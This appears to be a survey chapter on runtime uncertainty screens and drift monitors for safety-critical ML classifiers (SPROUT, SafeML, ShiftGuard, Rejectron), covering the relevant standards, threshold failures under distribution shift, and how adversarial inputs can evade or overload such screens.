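*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes SPROUT, a ready-made wrapper built by the same group. It needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any classifier. SPROUT calculates nine kinds of uncertainty measure. Some examine the input, for example by counting how many features lie outside their usual range. Others examine the model's class probabilities, or run additional classifiers and measure how far their predictions agree. A random forest of 30 trees then uses all the measures to decide whether to accept the model's prediction.

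This forest learns from other tasks what errors look like. The team ran eight classifiers on 33 public datasets, mostly about network attacks, biometric sensors and hardware failures. They trained the forest on more than 13 million predictions from 29 of the datasets and tested it on 1.8 million from the other four. A new user therefore need not collect a large record of their own model's errors, but SPROUT still needs the new task's training data to set up most of its measures.

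SPROUT always reduced the number of errors let through, but the number of correct answers it discarded varied. On one network dataset, logistic regression got 22.63% of inputs wrong. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of inputs, including all the errors, so it discarded almost no correct answers. On another, it removed half of a decision tree's errors but lowered the share of inputs answered correctly from 85.2% to 80.2%. Selective risk fell from 14.8% to about 8.4%, and 40% of the rejected predictions were correct.

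Measures based on agreement among additional classifiers received about 87% of the forest's decision weight. The model's own probabilities received about 6%, and the check for features outside their usual range about 3%. The agreement measures require running several more classifiers on each input, which may be too slow for a controller that has to respond within a tenth of a second. The team names speed as an open problem.

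### What current guidance asks for

Safety guidance supports monitoring and fallbacks in general terms. Khokhar and colleagues note that *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence*, a 2020 ISO/IEC technical report, calls for diagnostic measures that handle abnormal behaviour and bring the system to a secure state.

In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work together with them. It defines the operational design domain for each machine-learning component, not just for the whole aircraft, and includes limits on surroundings, location and time of day. Dario and colleagues also cite it to support the need to monitor for out-of-distribution inputs. Valentin and colleagues found that EASA's guidance divides monitoring into three parts. This division fits the runway test, where no single check caught more than a quarter of the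 errors.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, sets out a development cycle for road vehicles. Developers define safety requirements, specify and collect data, choose the model and the system around it, measure performance, and reduce the remaining risks. They repeat these steps until the evidence supports a safety argument, and keep monitoring after release. In this cycle, a screen and its fallback are ways to reduce risk, and each failure they reveal can lead to new data, a changed design or a narrower operating domain.

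Factory machinery has no equivalent yet, so Kurzidem and colleagues borrowed the automotive cycle. The machinery standards mainly require AI to meet the same safety requirements as conventional software, and they give little advice on models, metrics or ways to reduce errors. A more specific document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development when they wrote. They took their limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour from existing standards for machine controls and safety sensors. The limit applies to the finished safety function, so the designers still have to work out which error rate, coverage and fallback would meet it.

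## Inputs that drift, are new in kind or are made to deceive

A screen's threshold, its measured error rate and any conformal guarantee remain valid only while inputs in service resemble the calibration data. Inputs may drift away from that data gradually as sensors age or seasons change. They may also include something the training data never contained, or someone may alter them on purpose.

### Drift that shows only in groups of inputs

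A front distance of 0.8 metres is perfectly normal for the wall-following robot. If most readings are that short when few used to be, however, something has changed, even though no single reading is unusual. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, proposed a way to detect such changes in 2020:

1. During training, engineers store the distribution of each feature for each class.
2. In service, the monitor collects a window of recent inputs. Nobody has labelled these, so the model's own predictions have to stand in for the classes.
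3. For each feature, the monitor compares the cumulative distribution in the window with the one from training. A cumulative distribution gives, for every value, the share of samples at or below it.
4. The monitor turns the distance between the two distributions into an estimate of the model's accuracy. If the estimate is high, the system carries on. If it is low, a fallback or a human takes over.

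The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose the training data contain front distances of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 metres, and the window contains 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.7 metres.

| Distance | Training values at or below it | Window values at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.7 m | 20% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 0.8 m | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
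| 1.0 m | 40% | 80% | 0.4 |
| 1.7 m | 60% | 100% | 0.4 |
| 2.5 m | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is therefore 0.6. SafeML can also use other measures, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two curves and is 0.66 metres here.

With so few values, a gap of 0.6 means little, because two sets of five readings from the same distribution would differ by at least that much 36% of the time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) distinguishes a hypothesis test, which assesses whether the samples differ by more than chance would explain, from a distance, which measures how much they differ. The distinction matters more as windows grow. With 1,500 independent readings and a much larger training set, a gap of only 0.035 is significant at the 5% level, though it may have no effect on the model's accuracy.

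### What a window costs

Aslansefat and colleagues used a window of 1,500 samples in one demonstration. The robot would need 167 seconds to fill it. Once the window is full, each new reading replaces the oldest, so a sudden change shows up gradually. Suppose readings from a refurnished room are at a distance of 0.6 from the training data, and the alarm threshold is 0.1. The alarm sounds when the new readings make up a sixth of the window, which takes 250 readings, or 28 seconds. If the new readings are only just 0.1 away, the alarm takes the full 167 seconds.

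A shorter window reacts faster but may give false alarms. The robot takes about 150 seconds to go round the room once, so a window of 100 readings covers only one stretch of wall. The distances in that window will differ from those of the whole room even if nothing has changed. The usual significance levels do not account for this, because they assume independent readings.

A batch test also cannot identify which inputs are the problem. If a trolley stands beside the robot for one second, it affects nine of the 1,500 readings and can change the statistical distance by at most 0.006. The model may therefore steer the robot into the trolley without the test raising an alarm. When the test does raise an alarm, it casts doubt on every prediction in the window, including the correct ones. Because SafeML compares one feature at a time, it can miss new combinations of ordinary values, which is also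 the main weakness of range checks. It can supplement a screen that checks each input but cannot replace it.

### What SafeML has shown so far

The original results were preliminary. On a simple artificial dataset, a linear classifier's accuracy fell as low as 51% across ten test rounds. Both estimates of this accuracy were dangerously high, at 77% using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and 99% using a mixture of two other distances.

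The main test used CICIDS2017, a set of simulated network traffic with labelled attacks. Aslansefat and colleagues compared several distances with the accuracy of standard classifiers over 100 random splits of the data. The Kuiper and Wasserstein distances did best on a day of denial-of-service attacks. On a day of web attacks, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was also among the best, but the estimates varied a lot. Random splits contain no real drift, so these tests could not show whether SafeML would detect it. In the demonstration with the 1,500-sample window, the distance changed with the type of traffic, though one attack had too few samples to register. This shows that the inputs changed, but the classifier was not necessarily making mistakes. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that some models cope well with changed inputs.

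*Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, by Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, tested the method on objects cropped from street photographs. Of the 23 classes, road barriers had the lowest accuracy, 76% against an average of 91%, and a high distance from the training data. The team attributed this to the variety of barriers. The test images were again selected at random, so the result concerns differences between classes rather than drift. The software was too slow for use in a moving car, and the team did not settle on an alarm threshold. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes choosing the threshold as a challenge, although researchers have proposed ways to automate it.

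More recent work feeds the alarm into a model of the whole system's safety. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulated a vehicle that reads speed-limit signs while driving in a platoon. A Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, combined the sign, the SafeML result, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensors into probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". When the vehicle was driving below the limit that the model had read, a SafeML alarm raised the probability of critical failure from 4% to 54%. That was enough to trigger a simpler cruise-control mode, even though speed and distance looked normal.

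This version treats the pixels of a single image as the sample, so it doesn't have to wait for a window of inputs. But those pixels are not independent, and one photograph usually contains a narrower range of colours than thousands combined. A test that ignores this may flag ordinary photographs as abnormal. In the ten published cases with SafeML, all six misread signs raised an alarm, but so did two of the four that the model read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider such false alarms harmless because the fallback is safe. Ten cases, mostly chosen because the model was wrong, cannot show how often false alarms would occur. The alarm rule is also unclear, because the formula requires an abnormal result in any one colour channel, while a sentence below it requires all three.

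### A threshold carried into new conditions

Even without a drift alarm, a screen might limit errors if its threshold worked in the new conditions. With this in mind, Gogulapati's ShiftGuard compared confidence with feature distance. It set thresholds on up to 1,000 calibration images, using exact upper bounds corrected for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size. For a 5% limit on selective risk, a confidence score accepted 84.8% of the test images at an error rate of 2.05%. Adding feature distance reduced the share accepted to 80.6%, with an error rate of 2.21%. With only 250 calibration images, no threshold based wholly or partly on distance could meet the limit with the required statistical confidence.

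Despite its name, ShiftGuard has no results after a shift, and Gogulapati explicitly does not extend the guarantees to changed data.

Other studies have tested fixed thresholds on corrupted photographs, and in some of them the screens rejected far more inputs. In *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026), the share of rejected images rose from 35% to 68% as the corruption became more severe. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) used conformal prediction sets calibrated on clean images. The share of images with an empty set, which gives a system no answer to act on, ranged from 6% under moderate brightening to 76% under a severe change in contrast. These rejections and empty sets reduced availability, but the screens did at least withhold many answers.

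A threshold can also fail by accepting too many errors. Patel and Jung (2026) examined this in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* for car detection with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Four separately trained networks processed each scan, and the system rejected a detection if their estimates of the car's position differed too much or their confidence that a car was there was too low. This method checks outputs, but a threshold for screening inputs can fail in the same way.

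The team set thresholds in one condition and used them unchanged in another. The next table shows how the detections changed in four such transfers. "Separation" is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one. KITTI and nuScenes are public driving datasets, each with its own set of networks.

| Change of conditions | Separation | Share of detections that are wrong |
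|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.92 → 0.85 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.73 → 0.66 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 0.84 → 0.86 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.75 → 0.91 | 35% → 55% |

Even if an uncertainty score still separates right from wrong predictions well in new conditions, an old threshold may no longer meet its limit. In rain, the score separated right from wrong detections as well as before. But with a threshold chosen for a 10% limit, the selective risk (the share of accepted detections that are wrong), averaged over scans, rose from 9% to 17%. One reason is that there were more wrong detections before screening. Suppose a screen accepts 80% of correct predictions and 10% of wrong ones. If 10% of predictions are wrong, its selective risk is 0.01/0.73, or 1.4%. If 30% are wrong, it is 0.03/0.59, or 5.1%.

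Uncertainty scores can also shift between datasets. They separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI than on nuScenes, but both kinds of detection received lower scores on KITTI. The threshold from nuScenes therefore accepted about 25% of wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

With a stricter limit of 1%, transferred thresholds that met the limit accepted at most 29% of correct detections. Thresholds chosen in the new condition did little better, so most of the loss of correct detections came from the limit itself, not from the transfer.

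These results assume that scans are independent, although neighbouring scans show nearly the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they could not show that any transferred threshold broke its limit, or that any met the 1% limit. Even with no errors, they would have needed at least 299 recordings to choose a threshold for that limit and another 368 to test it, but the nuScenes validation set has only 150. The evidence for the failures is suggestive, but a manufacturer would need much more data from each condition to prove that a threshold is safe there.

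Monitoring coverage does not reliably reveal the problem either. In Zhou and Wang's test with artificial groups, new groups raised the share of trials that broke the limit from 0% to 27%, while coverage fell only from 64% to 62%. The effect depended on which groups were new. Their detector of AI-generated images never broke its 20% limit when the test included at most one of the three hardest image generators, but always did when all three were present.

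One remedy is to reweight the calibration data. If night driving makes up 2% of the calibration set but 20% of real use, each night example counts ten times and each day example about 0.8 times. This reduces precision, so 10,000 examples weighted this way give only about as much precision as 3,800 unweighted ones. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) states that a guarantee of this kind requires the relation between inputs and errors to stay the same, and no input to be more than a known number of times as common in service as in calibration. Reweighting cannot correct for night driving if the calibration data could never have included it.

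### When a screen can learn to recognise new kinds of input

Something wholly new, such as a traffic sign introduced after training, has no past examples to reweight, so a screen has to recognise it as new from known examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues study when any algorithm can learn to do this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of their 2022 conference paper.

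In one formulation of out-of-distribution detection, an algorithm receives labelled examples of known classes. In service, it must classify known inputs correctly and label all others "new". The task is learnable if the algorithm's average error approaches that of the best available classifier as the training set grows. This must happen for every combination of known and new inputs under consideration, at a rate that does not depend on the combination.

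If known and new inputs can overlap, no algorithm can always learn the best screen from known inputs alone. Suppose certain sensor readings come from a familiar wall in one building but usually come from a new kind of glass door in another. The training data contain only known inputs, so they can be identical for both buildings. The best screen would accept the readings in the first building and reject them in the second, but an algorithm trained on the same data must treat them the same way in both.

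Learning to detect new inputs can fail even if they never overlap with known ones. A finite training set leaves out some rare inputs of known kinds, and these may look just like new inputs. For standard fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable in this setting if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With enough data, a screen could then memorise all the known inputs that matter and reject the rest. Digital sensors produce a finite number of inputs, but in practice there are too many to memorise. If each of the robot's 24 sensors had 1,000 possible values, there would be 10⁷² combinations.

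The theoretical results are more favorable when designers can narrow down which inputs may appear. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images if new images clearly differ from the known ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability. Roughly, it lets the amount of data required vary from case to case instead of requiring one amount that suffices for all. Several of the negative results become positive under this definition. However, a designer who doesn't know which case applies will still find it hard to tell when there is enough data.

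### Limiting errors on arbitrary inputs

Two years before the conference paper by Fang and colleagues, *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved a guarantee that seems to conflict with these results. It limits the errors on any test inputs, even ones chosen by an adversary who knows the model. This is possible because the system may reject inputs, and it receives the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before rejecting any.

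In a simple case, the input has one feature, and the correct answer is "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it. Suppose the training data show "yes" from 2 to 5, and "no" below 1 and above 7. The interval must then start between 1 and 2 and end between 5 and 7. A screen that rejects inputs in those two gaps will never let a wrong answer through. It can even accept an input of 1,000, far from all the training data, because under this rule every input above 7 must be a "no".

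For more complicated rules, their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It trains a classifier on the labelled data.
2. It searches for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
3. It rejects every input on which the two disagree.
4. It repeats the search among the remaining inputs until no classifier disagrees on more than a small share of them.

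This works because the true rule is one of the classifiers in the search. If the first classifier were still wrong on many accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, so the search could not have ended.

With n training inputs and n test inputs, both the share of test inputs that are accepted and wrong and the share of unaltered inputs that the screen rejects are, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

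√((2d/n) × log₂ 2n) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that this type of classifier can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with the robot's 24 features, d is 25. Getting both shares down to 1% would take about 12.3 million labelled readings and as many unlabelled ones, or nearly 16 days of driving for each set. The robot would need the second set before it could determine which predictions to accept.

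The guarantee also assumes that the true rule never changes and that this type of classifier can represent it. Linear classifiers cannot represent the rule in the robot task. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best classifier of the chosen type is wrong on a small share η of inputs, no method can guarantee rates of error and rejection much below √η, which is on the order of 10% when η is 1%.

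Their result does not contradict the one by Fang and colleagues, because the two teams define success differently and give the learner different information.

| | Fang and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognise inputs of new classes | Avoid accepting wrong predictions |
| Right answer for an unfamiliar input | "New" | One of the known classes |
| Data | Labelled known inputs | Labelled known inputs and the unlabelled test batch |
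| Main assumption | Depends on which known and new inputs may occur | A fixed rule of limited complexity |
| Limit on rejecting unfamiliar inputs | None, since rejection is correct | None, even if the prediction was right |

A new type of traffic sign fits the first column, because none of the known labels is correct. A parked trolley fits the second, because there is still a correct steering command even though the situation is new.

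### Inputs made to deceive

An attacker can exploit the difference between what the screen measures and what the model uses. The runway and drone screens reduced each image to four numbers, such as average brightness. Many different images share the same four values, and the model may respond to patterns they don't capture. An altered image can therefore stay inside every accepted range and still change the prediction. Measuring more features makes such an attack harder, but every screen leaves out some information, and a learned score can be wrong.

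Whether a detector catches manipulated inputs depends on what the adversary knows. *Beyond Perturbations*, by Goldwasser and colleagues, cites a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner got past all ten of the proposed detection methods they examined. That result is old and covers only those ten methods, but it shows why a detector's success against people who do not know about it is weak evidence of security. Many real adversaries are less sophisticated. A 2019 study by Yuan and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that people who evaded filters for explicit images used obvious distortions rather than subtle ones. A check on image properties is more likely to catch obvious distortions.

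Repetition is also a problem for any screen that checks each input separately. An adversary who finds one input that the screen accepts and the model gets wrong can submit it repeatedly, so no fixed screen can guarantee a low error rate on inputs the adversary chooses. Rejectron can detect this repetition because it examines the whole batch, where a dense cluster of suspicious inputs stands out. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters, using a test set with many copies of letters the model had misclassified, and most of the inputs that a version of their method rejected were these copies. SafeML might also detect heavy repetition, but altering one input in a window of 1,500 changes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance by less than 0.001.

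An adversary can deprive the system of predictions even if the screen rejects every altered input. Rejectron's guarantee limits rejections only of unaltered inputs, so the total share rejected can be as high as that limit plus the share of altered inputs. If a screen normally rejects 2% of inputs and an adversary alters 30%, the screen may reject up to 32%. If the fallback fails on 1% of rejected inputs, its failures rise from 0.02% to as much as 0.32% of all inputs.

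Averages understate the danger, because an adversary can force a rejection when the fallback is least effective. In the driving simulation by Guerin and colleagues, the first alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a single forced rejection could have ended the trip. A forced rejection would be more dangerous for a drone that responds by opening its parachute. Loosening the threshold would make rejections harder to force but also let more wrong predictions through. A fallback that uses a different sensor gives better protection, provided the adversary cannot disturb both sensors.
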